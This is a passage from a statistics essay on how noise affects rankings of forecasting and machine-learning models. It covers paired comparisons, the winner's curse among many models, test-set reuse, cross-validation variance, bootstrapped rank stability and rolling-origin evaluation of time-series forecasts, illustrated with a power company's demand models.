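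The more alike two models are, the more pairing helps. A would win 94% of the time with a correlation of 0.95 and 69% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, which may be more realistic in some fields. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The paper also shows that, on a test of 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the 5% significance level if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and by 8 if the evaluator uses it. Also averaging several answers to each question reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

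The standard error is the standard deviation of the 400 loss differences divided by 20, so the correlation doesn't have to be estimated separately. This only requires saving each model's error on every case, because a table of average scores doesn't preserve the individual errors.

The calculations so far treat the two models as fixed. Suppose the company wants to know which method is better, and that each refit moves a model's expected MAE up or down with a standard deviation of 0.04 kWh, independently for the two methods. The standard error of the difference then grows to 0.085 kWh, and the better method wins 72% of the time. Even an infinite number of test cases would raise this only to 81%, because the company would still have fitted each method only once.

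### Twenty models

Now suppose the company tests 20 models, all exactly equally good, with a true MAE of 2.5 kWh. Each has a standard error of 0.10, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The shared part of the noise moves all the scores together and can't affect the ranking. What remains is each model's own luck, with a standard deviation of

$$0.10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.8} = 0.045 \text{ kWh}.$$

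The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winner therefore looks about 0.084 kWh (3%) better than the average model by luck alone. The company's table would typically run from about 2.42 kWh for the winner to 2.58 kWh for the last-place model, and a reader could easily think of reasons why the top models did so well.

If one of the 20 models is truly better than the others by 0.05 kWh, it beats any particular rival 78.5% of the time. To come first, it has to beat all 19 at once, which happens only about 26% of the time.

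| Number of models | Winner's luck, in standard deviations | Winner's luck, in kWh | Chance that a model better by 0.05 kWh comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.069 | 38% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.084 | 26% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.101 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.112 | 10% |

The luck in the winner's score grows slowly with the number of models, rising by less than two-thirds from 10 models to 100. But even a small increase can make it larger than the true differences between good models, and the chance of picking the best one falls quickly. A larger test set only partly helps. With 1,730 cases, the better model would beat a single rival 95% of the time but would come first among 20 models only about two-thirds of the time.

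These figures rely on a normal approximation with equal standard errors and equal correlations. In a real table, some models' scores are noisier than others, and those models are more likely to rank first or last.

The mistake does the company little harm, because installing one of the other 19 models adds 0.05 kWh of error per forecast. It does more harm in a paper that presents the winner's 3% lead as evidence for a new method.

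### How the measure affects the noise

Some measures need more cases than others to be equally precise. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the measure itself, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\text{SD}(|e|)}{\mathbb{E}|e|} \text{ for MAE}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa - 1}}{2} \text{ for RMSE},$$

where $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[e^4]/(\mathbb{E}[e^2])^2$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, and the errors average zero. For MedAE, it depends on how densely the error sizes cluster around their median. The table gives each value before the division by $\sqrt n$.

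| Distribution of the errors | RMSE | MAE | MedAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | **0.71** | 0.76 | 1.17 |
| Laplace | 1.12 | **1.00** | 1.44 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.41 | **0.92** | 1.22 |

With 400 test cases and normal errors, RMSE is slightly more precise than MAE, with a relative standard error of 3.5% against 3.8%. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the figures are 7.1% for RMSE and 4.6% for MAE, and RMSE needs about 2.35 times as many cases to be equally precise. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, the kurtosis is not finite and the standard error formula for RMSE no longer applies. A ranking by RMSE then depends largely on which rare, very large errors happen to fall in the test set.

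Such extreme errors don't affect MedAE, but it is still noisier than MAE in all three rows because it uses only the errors near the middle of the sorted list. On a fixed test set, R² ranks models exactly as RMSE does, so its rankings are just as noisy.

The correlation between two models' penalties can also differ from one measure to another, so you can't tell from the table which measure separates the models best. Low noise is also not a reason to score by MAE if the company needs forecasts of the mean.

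### The winner's score is too good

Each of the 20 test scores is right on average, but the lowest of them tends to be too low, because the model that comes first is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. That luck won't carry over to new data. In the example, the winner scores about 2.42 kWh on the test, but its expected score next year is 2.5 kWh. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it can occur even when nobody cheats or tunes a model.

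The best validation score after tuning is biased in the same way. A 2010 paper by Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot, cited in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), showed that this bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes a study in which tuned models often did worse on test data than on validation data, especially on datasets of about 1,000 cases or fewer.

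As after tuning, the cure is to score the winner once on fresh cases. A company with 800 cases could choose among the 20 models on 400 and score the winner on the other 400. The new score still has a standard error of 0.10 kWh, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. The price is a less reliable choice, because only half the cases went into it. (Cross-validation uses the cases more efficiently, but choosing the best cross-validated score biases that score too.)

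### Using the same test set again and again

Luck can distort a test score more when a team repeatedly checks the score and changes the model than when it chooses once from a fixed list of models. Suppose a team tries 100 small changes that have no real effect, and each moves the test MAE up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.005 kWh. If the team keeps only the best change, it gains about 0.013 kWh by luck. If it keeps every change that lowers the score, it gains on average $0.4 \times 0.005 = 0.002$ kWh per attempt. After 100 attempts, if the effects are independent and add up, the model looks 0.2 kWh (8%) better even though it hasn't improved.

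Once people choose models in response to test scores, the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply, even if the test cases stay secret. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), a guarantee can then require much more data. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a partial remedy, a leaderboard that changes a team's score only after a sufficiently large improvement, so the team can't use small chance gains to guide its next submission.

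By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines a competition entry whose public score came from 103 images. Changes that improved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private test data as well, while smaller ones didn't. The estimated noise was 0.005 to 0.008, so a public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of being a real improvement.

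### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Most studies of reused test sets have found less overfitting than is theoretically possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that had been used intensively for nearly ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

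However, the order of the models hardly changed, and the newer models' advantage grew. One extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old images, that advantage should have shrunk, because the newer models had had more opportunity to adapt. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

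In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 entries. During a competition, teams see their scores on a public part of the test set, but their scores on a private part decide the winner. Kaggle had usually divided the data at random, so a large gap between the two scores would point to overfitting. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The gaps were slightly larger among the top tenth of entries, but typically under one percentage point. Most outliers had very small test sets, such as one with 90 public cases, or splits that weren't random.

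To measure the effect of reusing the test set, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five classification tasks and used the test set to choose hyperparameters for eight architectures per task. This inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, in most cases less than the variation between runs. The average ranking stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places. However, when only one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 tuned models overtook a rival.

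In their experiments, chance differences between runs changed the ranking of eight models about twice as much as tuning on the test set did. When all the models were tuned on the test set instead of the validation set, between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models changed order within a run, depending on the task. Between two ordinary runs with no test-set tuning, between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs changed order.

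One explanation, developed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 20-model example, raising the correlation between the models' penalties from 0.8 to 0.95 halves the winner's luck, from 0.084 to 0.042 kWh. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) lists other explanations. One is that a test with many classes is harder to exploit, but this has no obvious counterpart in regression.

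Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification. Roelofs and colleagues left the question open for regression, partly because they would have needed individual predictions to deal with outliers, and Fregonara and colleagues didn't test regression either. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) cites the M5 sales-forecasting competition as a classic case of drastic differences between public and private results. But M5's public and private scores came from different weeks, so changes in sales may explain the differences as much as overfitting.

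A new test set can preserve most of a ranking and still change the winner. Recht and colleagues compared ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, a range so wide that almost any new test set would keep most of the models in order. But the leader was only 0.4 percentage points ahead of the fourth-placed model. On the new images, the original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model came first, though both scored 72.2% to one decimal place. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately ignored changes of rank because noise alone can reorder nearly equal entries.

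Sarkar (2026) found the same contrast in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, where he ranked eight language models after testing each on at most 22 prompts. He redrew the prompts thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The last model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, while the first stayed first in only 68%.

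## Cross-validation, repeated splits and the bootstrap

Suppose the power company has 2,000 household-days of data and tests its models on 400 of them, chosen at random. The obvious remedy for an unlucky draw is to draw again. Analysts do this in several ways, which differ in what they redraw and what they hold fixed.

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the cases and splits them into k folds of equal size. With k = 5, each fold holds 400 household-days. She fits every method on folds 2 to 5 and scores it on fold 1, then refits it on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores it on fold 2, and so on. After five rounds, every case has been in the test fold exactly once. A method's score is the average of its five fold scores.

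Repeated random splitting, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws a new test set for each split instead of using folds. Each time, the analyst picks 400 test cases at random, fits the model on the other 1,600 and records the score. She can run as many splits as she likes, because the number doesn't depend on the size of the test set. The draws are independent, so the test sets overlap. After five splits, about a third of the cases (0.8⁵ = 33%) have not appeared in any test set, and some have appeared two or three times.

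To bootstrap the test cases, the analyst fits each method once and saves its error on each of the 400 cases. She then draws 400 cases from these with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all, and recomputes the scores. Repeating this 10,000 times takes little computing because she never refits the models.

| Procedure | Training cases | Test cases | Fits per method |
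|---|---|---|---|
| k-fold cross-validation | redrawn for each fold | every case once | k |
| K random splits | redrawn for each split | a new random draw each time | K |
| Bootstrap of test cases | fixed | redrawn from one test set | 1 |

The spread of the bootstrap scores estimates how much the scores would vary over other test sets of the same size. It misses the variation from training. In the earlier example with two household models, the bootstrap would put the standard error of the difference in MAE at about 0.063 kWh. That is right for comparing the two fitted models, but for comparing the methods behind them the figure was 0.085. (An analyst can also bootstrap the training data and refit on each draw, but then every draw costs a fit.)

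Cross-validation refits the model for each fold, so its score describes a method rather than one model. Here the score is for that method trained on 1,600 cases, although the company will probably train its final model on all 2,000. The difference rarely matters much, but rankings can depend on the amount of training data. When Eve and colleagues trained neural networks to find cancer in tissue images, DenseNet121 did better than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images but worse with 240.

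All of these procedures treat the cases as unrelated. If the data contain many days from each household, the analyst should keep each household's days together when splitting or resampling. Data ordered in time need splits that follow date order, which the next section covers.

### Why more splits can't remove all the noise

Let σ² be the variance of a single-split score over fresh datasets, and let τ be the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. The average over K splits contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, all divided by K², so

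$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches τ, which is positive because the splits share data. If the 2,000 household-days happen to include many from homes that stood empty over a holiday, those days turn up in one test set after another, and reshuffling can't add household-days that the company never collected.

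In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio suggested approximating τ by σ² times the share of the cases used for testing. The approximation would be exact if the penalty on a case didn't depend on which other cases the model had trained on. Then, after a great many splits, every case would have been tested about equally often, and the average would have about the same variance as one test on all 2,000 cases. That is a fifth of the variance of a test on 400 cases, because there are five times as many cases.

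The table shows the result for a 20% test share. The last two columns use the earlier example of two methods whose MAEs differ by 0.05 kWh and leave out variation from refitting.

| Random splits | Variance | Standard error of the difference (kWh) | Chance that the better method comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 0.063 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.36σ² | 0.038 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.24σ² | 0.031 | 95% |
| no limit | 0.20σ² | 0.028 | 96% |

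Under the same approximation, ordinary five-fold cross-validation reaches 0.20σ² with only five fits, because it tests each case exactly once. So a few splits bring most of the benefit, and there seems to be little reason to add more.

### How much 200 splits are worth

Eve and colleagues tested this view and found it too pessimistic for some methods. They drew small datasets from very large sources, so they could measure each fitted model's expected error almost exactly on cases they had set aside (100,000 in the simulations). Subtracting that expected error from the model's test score left only the noise in that score. They measured the variance of this noise for an average over K splits, then calculated how large a test set a single split would need to get the same variance. They call the ratio of that size to the actual test set size the sample gain.

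Their main simulation was a regression task with 1,000 training cases and a 20% test share, scored by MSE and repeated 1,000 times. After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for a method that averages many randomised decision trees, and 10 for a small neural network. It was 15 for "random features", a ridge regression on 50 random transformations of the inputs, which it redraws for each fit. Using 200 splits was therefore equivalent to using a test set about five times as large for a deterministic method such as ridge regression, and about fifteen times as large for random features.

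Nadeau and Bengio's approximation predicts a gain of 4.9 after 200 splits, so it was almost exactly right for ridge regression. Two ridge regressions trained on mostly the same cases make nearly the same error on a given household-day, so testing that day again adds very little. Two random-feature models may make quite different errors on it, and averaging these cancels some of the noise. The researchers express this as

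$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega},$$

where the redundancy ω is the test share multiplied by the correlation between two models' penalties on the same held-out case. With a correlation of 1 and a 20% test share, the gain can't exceed 5. By this formula, a gain of 15 after 200 splits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

On real data, the researchers stopped at 20 splits. They trained four image networks on the tissue scans and three language models on the star ratings of reviews, and the gains reached about 11. In every setting, simulated or real, the gain was still rising at five splits. Many people stop there because five-fold cross-validation has by then tested every case.

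A sample gain of 15 doesn't mean that the cross-validated score is 15 times less variable. The gain leaves out differences in the models' true accuracy, which don't average out completely either, because all the splits take their training cases from the same dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, all the models are worse.

More splits require more computing. Fitting 200 ridge regressions takes moments, but few teams have the resources to train a large network 200 times. An analyst can estimate the redundancy after three to five splits and stop if it is high. Across 663 simulated set-ups, the estimate after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain at 20 splits. The estimate requires a score that is an average over cases, so it works with MAE and MSE but not with R² or MedAE. Many researchers don't cross-validate at all. Of 10,963 healthcare studies covered by systematic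 reviews of machine learning, fewer than 14% reportedly did.

### A method can win most splits and lose on average

Averaging over more splits can also shift the ranking from favouring the method that wins most often to favouring the one with the lower mean error. Suppose method A always has an error of 20 MWh, while method B has an error of 19 MWh on 90% of splits and fails on the other 10%, with an error of 40 MWh. B wins 90% of single splits, but its mean error is 21.1 MWh, so A is better on average. If the failures are independent and there is no other noise, A ranks first 10% of the time on a single split, 41% of the time on an average over five splits, and 88% of the time on an average over 20. The percentage rises because a larger set of splits is more likely to include at least one of B's failures.

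This happened with XLM-RoBERTa, the language model that usually beat BERT but occasionally failed to learn. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT's mean accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than XLM-RoBERTa's. Eve and colleagues found that BERT came first in 24% of 50 repetitions with a single split (at most 18% with a larger test set), 30% with five splits and 56% with 20 splits.

The 56% success rate with 20 splits is hardly better than a coin toss, so using 20 splits mostly removed a bias towards the wrong answer. Whether that answer was wrong depends on what the user wants. Someone who retrains automatically every night and never looks at the result should care about the mean. Someone who trains once can often spot a failed run on validation data and start again, so XLM-RoBERTa may well be the better choice for them. The method to evaluate is then "train, check and retrain if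 necessary", with the check using only each split's training data.

### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

Analysts often report a cross-validated score with a standard error, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the K scores by √K. That formula is for independent scores, but these scores come from overlapping data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their cases, and every case tested in one fold is used to train the models for the other four. With random splits, the test sets overlap too.

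The algebra shows how large the mistake is for random splits. Scores from one dataset rise and fall together, so their spread around their own average reflects only σ² − τ. Dividing by K gives (σ² − τ)/K, whereas the true variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2-\tau}{K} + \tau.$$

The usual standard error therefore omits τ, the part that more splits can't reduce. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, with 20% of the data used for testing, this standard error is too small by a factor of 1.5 at five splits, 2.4 at 20 and 7 at 200. With enough splits, any difference could be made to look significant.

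Their correction replaces the factor 1/K with 1/K + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. For two methods scored on the same splits, let $\bar d$ be the average difference in score and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the K differences. The corrected test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

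which the analyst compares with a Student t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The extra term follows from the approximation for τ, so the correction is approximate too. No exact one is available. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no estimator of the variance that is linear or quadratic in the individual penalties is unbiased in general. In 2004, Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on the errors of a single k-fold run is unbiased for every distribution.

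The corrected test limits false positives but has low power. With a 20% test share, the square root never falls below 0.5, however many splits the analyst runs. The average difference must therefore be about as large as the standard deviation of the differences across splits to reach the 5% level.

Eve and colleagues measured how weak it is on the tissue images. They used 50 repetitions and a test set of about 245,000 images to establish the true order of each pair of networks. They then checked how often one run of cross-validation got the order right and how often the corrected test detected the difference.

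| Better network, rival and number of training images | True gap in accuracy (points) | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Test detects the gap, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101, 80 | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121, 240 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101, 400 | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101, 640 | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 32% |

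When the researchers compared a network with itself, the test with 20 splits falsely reported a difference less than 3% of the time on average, below the nominal 5%. But in nine of the 14 comparisons with an established difference, it missed that difference in all 50 runs. So a non-significant result from one cross-validation run is poor evidence that two methods are equally good, and the order of their averages may still be the best available guide to which is better.

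### Reporting how often each model keeps its place

A table of 20 models has 190 pairs, and a standard error for each would be hard to read. A simpler way to show the uncertainty is to bootstrap the ranking. The analyst saves every model's penalty on every test case, draws a new set of cases with replacement, and ranks all the models by their scores on that draw. After repeating this several thousand times, she reports how often each model kept its original place. Using the same draw for all the models preserves the pairing that cancels much of the noise.

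The 68% for the leader in Sarkar's ranking of language models comes from such a column. The runner-up also kept its place in 68% of the redraws, the four models in the middle in only 27 to 48%, and the second-to-last in 86%. However, the column doesn't show that the leader had completed only three of the 22 prompts, which means its average covered far fewer cases than most of its rivals' did.

A figure of 68% gives the leader little support, because it is no higher than two equally good models would typically produce. The redraws scatter around the observed difference rather than the true one. If the observed difference is $d$ and its standard error is $s$, the leader keeps first place in about $\Phi(|d|/s)$ of the redraws. When two models are exactly equal, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. The leader of two equal models therefore keeps first place in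 75% of the redraws on average, and one time in ten it does so in more than 95%.

Forecasting contests can use the same method. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a course at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which students forecast returns on the German stock index DAX, and temperature and wind speed in Berlin, every Wednesday for one winter. The students gave five quantiles for each quantity rather than one number, so the contest scored probabilistic forecasts, using the piecewise linear scoring function for quantiles. The organisers ranked the 21 forecasters in 15 categories (three quantities at five horizons each) and averaged the ranks.

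To see how far the result depended on particular weeks, they drew 14 weeks with replacement from the 14 stock-market weeks and 13 from the 13 weather weeks, then ranked everyone again. They used the same weeks for temperature and wind because the two are related. They repeated this 10,000 times. The top five, who competed under the names of fictional characters, had these records.

| Actual place | Alias | Share of wins | Average place | Place or better in 99% of histories |
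|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yoda | 48.5% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2 | Phoebe Buffay | 31.8% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | Hot Pie | 10.2% | 3.2 | 7 |
| 4 | Shaggydog | 3.1% | 4.1 | 8 |
| 5 | Kylo Ren | 1.2% | 5.1 | 9 |

The actual winner thus won slightly less than half of the histories. Bracher and colleagues call the results reassuring, and I agree that they separate strong forecasters from weak ones, since one of the top two won about 80% of the histories and ten of the 21 forecasters never won. The results are less reassuring about who deserved first prize, and the runner-up came first when the organisers added up the raw scores instead of averaging ranks.

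Some analysts instead draw subsamples of the test set without replacement, and the result then depends on the subsample's size. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 language models on 899 questions. In a preliminary run, the leader stayed first in 94% of random subsamples containing half the questions, 98% of those containing 70%, and all of those containing 90%. The percentage rises largely because bigger subsamples are closer to the whole test, so their averages vary less. If a subsample contains a share $q$ of the cases, the variance of its average around the full average is $(1-q)/q$ times that of a bootstrap draw. The standard deviation for 90% subsamples is therefore only a third of the bootstrap's. Half-size subsamples vary as much as the bootstrap does, so 94% is the figure to quote.

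Jin and colleagues warn that gaps under about two percentage points can't be resolved at the 95% level. The threshold may be closer to four points. The leader was 3.25 points ahead of the next model but still lost first place in 6% of the half-size subsamples, which suggests a standard error of about two points for the difference.

### When the splits agree

With enough data and clear differences, results can hold in nearly every redraw. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, studied series that are mostly zeros, such as sales of slow-moving products, and scored methods on how well they ranked the next 64 periods by the chance of any activity. For each of six time series foundation models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the series. They compared each classifier with the foundation model's own point forecast, with two methods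 trained on the raw history, and with the same classifier trained on a copy of the model with random weights.

On each of four daily datasets, the researchers divided the series into training, validation and test sets five times and refitted the classifiers. They made four comparisons for each of six models on each dataset, using two measures, for a total of 192. In 169 of these, the same side was better in all five splits. Of the 23 exceptions, 21 came from a dataset of Amazon purchases on which no method did much better than chance. The datasets were also large, with between about 1,100 and 26,000 test series each, compared with Sarkar's 22 prompts or the students' 14 weeks.

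These results also provide a check on the bootstrap. Schoess and von Wangenheim computed a 95% interval for each comparison by resampling whole series while holding the fitted models fixed. The interval excluded zero in 174 comparisons, and all five splits agreed in 168 of them. It included zero in the other 18, and the splits disagreed in 17 of those. This method takes little compute and ignores training variation, yet it identified almost exactly the comparisons whose results stayed the same when the researchers redrew the series and refitted the classifiers.

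The agreement is weaker evidence than five separate studies would be. Each split used 90% of the series for training, so any two splits shared at least 80% of all the series as training data. The authors describe the counts as a measure of robustness to re-splitting and refitting, "not independent replication". The training and test series also covered the same calendar dates, so the splits couldn't be used to test whether the same methods would win in a different year.

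## Whether rankings carry over to other test periods

Redrawing cases from one stretch of time can't show how the models would have ranked in another. Suppose the power company tests its two household models on 10,000 households for a winter, which gives 900,000 household-days. The standard error of the difference in MAE, which was 0.063 kWh with 400 household-days, would fall to about 0.001 kWh if the 900,000 cases were unrelated. A bootstrap would then put the same model first in almost every redraw.

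But these cases are related, because all 10,000 households had the same weather, holidays and electricity prices. If the winter was mild and Model B does well in mild weather, B benefits in every home, and adding another 10,000 homes from the same winter wouldn't change that.

Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the part of the loss difference that all households share in a given period, and $\sigma_u$ that of the part specific to each household. With $N$ households and $T$ independent periods, the average loss difference has variance

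$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{NT}.$$

Adding households shrinks only the second term. Suppose there are enough households to make that term negligible, and Model A's long-run MAE is 0.05 kWh lower than Model B's, but this advantage varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 0.06 kWh.

| Quarters tested | Standard error (kWh) | Chance that A comes first |
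|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.030 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.021 | 99% |

So a test on one quarter is a sample of one, and its true standard error is about 45 times what the bootstrap suggests.

Days within a quarter aren't independent either, because hot and cold days come in runs. If the correlation between loss differences is 0.7 from one day to the next and decays geometrically, 100 days estimate the average difference about as precisely as 18 independent days would. An analyst can allow for this by bootstrapping blocks of consecutive days instead of single days, but if the winter was mild, none of the blocks will contain a cold snap.

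The long-run difference may also change, for instance if half the town installs heat pumps. Testing on many past periods shows how much A's advantage has varied, but it can't rule out a change that has never happened before.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

The standard way to test on several periods is rolling-origin evaluation. An origin is the last date whose data the models may use for a given forecast.

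1. Choose a first origin that leaves enough data before it for training and several test periods after it.
2. Fit every model on the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the next $h$ days or months (the horizon) and save each model's errors.
4. Move the origin forward by a fixed step and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.
5. Average each model's errors, and also compare the models origin by origin.

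Suppose the company has data from January to November and receives its meter readings a month late. Four rounds would look like this.

| Round | Training, expanding window | Training, fixed window | Gap | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan–Jun | Jan–Jun | Jul | Aug |
| 2 | Jan–Jul | Feb–Jul | Aug | Sep |
| 3 | Jan–Aug | Mar–Aug | Sep | Oct |
| 4 | Jan–Sep | Apr–Sep | Oct | Nov |

An expanding window keeps all the old data, while a fixed window drops the oldest month each time. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series. A fixed window makes sense if old data make the forecasts worse, but the analyst has to choose its length. Leaving a gap between the training and test data prevents the model from training on readings that would not have arrived when the forecast was made. Some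 analysts also leave a gap to make the two sets less dependent.

The analyst can refit the models at every origin, or fit them once and then supply only new inputs. The test should copy what the company will do, because the choice can affect the ranking. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports such a reversal at an air-quality station in Elche, Spain. It compared boosted trees, a seasonal time-series model and persistence, which repeats the last value.

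*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) examines the same problem at many sites. It counts a reversal when the winner under a static split fails to win under rolling-origin evaluation on at least four of seven daily horizons. Both procedures test on the last two years of each series, so the size of the test set can't explain a reversal. But rolling-origin evaluation refits the models every month, whereas the static models are fitted without the last quarter of the pre-test history. A reversal may therefore mean that one model gains more from recent data, and it doesn't show how either model would perform in a different two years.

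If the forecast horizon is longer than the step between origins, the test periods overlap. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3 and several classical methods on 1,000 monthly series, forecasting 18 months ahead from up to three origins 12 months apart. Consecutive test periods shared six months, so an unusual event in those months could count twice. The paper therefore averaged each series' errors over its origins and treated the series, not the 2,932 test periods, as the independent cases. This deals with the overlap, but errors can still be correlated across series if a recession hits hundreds of them at once.

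TimesFM-3 was significantly better than exponential smoothing, although it won on only 54% of the series. The paper reports no detectable difference among AutoARIMA (which automatically selects a classical time-series model), a combination forecast and TimesFM-3. It also cautions that some of the series may have been in TimesFM-3's training data.

Large forecasting competitions have often tested on a single period. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) notes that the M competitions, a long-running series of forecasting contests, scored forecasts from one origin. The paper used several origins on the M4 and M5 data to measure how much forecasts for the same date change as new data arrive. A more general reason to use several origins, given in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), is that one test window may miss seasonal patterns,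 trends and anomalies. The origins have to be far enough apart for this to work, because thirty origins in one January cover only that month.

### When cross-validation is valid for a time series

Rolling-origin evaluation never tests on the data before the first origin, which is a real drawback if the series is short. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation would test on every day once. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* that it can be used for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict each value only from earlier values of the same series.

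To apply it, the analyst turns the series into rows, each containing one day's demand and the demand on, for example, the previous seven days, then shuffles the rows into folds. If those seven values capture everything in the past that helps predict the next day, the rest of that day's demand is new noise, which neighbouring rows do little to predict. If the model misses something persistent, such as a heatwave, its errors on neighbouring days will be similar, and shuffling will leak information about the test days into the training data.

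Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors aren't enough. Let $\mu_i$ be the predictable part of day $i$'s demand, $\varepsilon_i$ the noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ the forecast from a model fitted without row $i$. The expected squared error on that row is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i\big].$$

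Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the last term is zero, because the noise variance is the same for every model and the middle term measures how far the model is from the truth. The last term is zero when cases are independent, because the noise in a held-out case can't affect a model that never saw the case. In a time series, that noise can affect the model through later rows. For example, if the analyst holds out Monday's row but trains on Tuesday's, the fitted model still depends on Monday's noise, because that noise is part of Monday's demand, which is an input in Tuesday's row. The resulting bias can differ between models and change their order.

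The bias disappears as the series gets longer. Lusompa proves that it generally exists in finite samples but doesn't estimate its size, so his proof doesn't show whether it matters for a series of several hundred days. He suggests cross-validation methods that leave out whole blocks of time.

In *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic (2020) tested several ways of estimating a model's error on 174 real time series. They made the estimates from the first 70% of each series and compared them with the model's actual error on the last 30%. Blocked cross-validation, which uses unshuffled stretches of time as folds, worked well for stationary series, whose statistical properties don't change over time. For non-stationary series, the most accurate method was to pick several cut-off dates at random, train on the stretch before each date and test on the stretch after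 it.

These results differ from earlier ones that favoured cross-validation. In a preprint of the study, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) explain that the earlier comparisons mostly used artificial stationary series and averaged cross-validation results over many folds, but tested the out-of-sample method on only one period.

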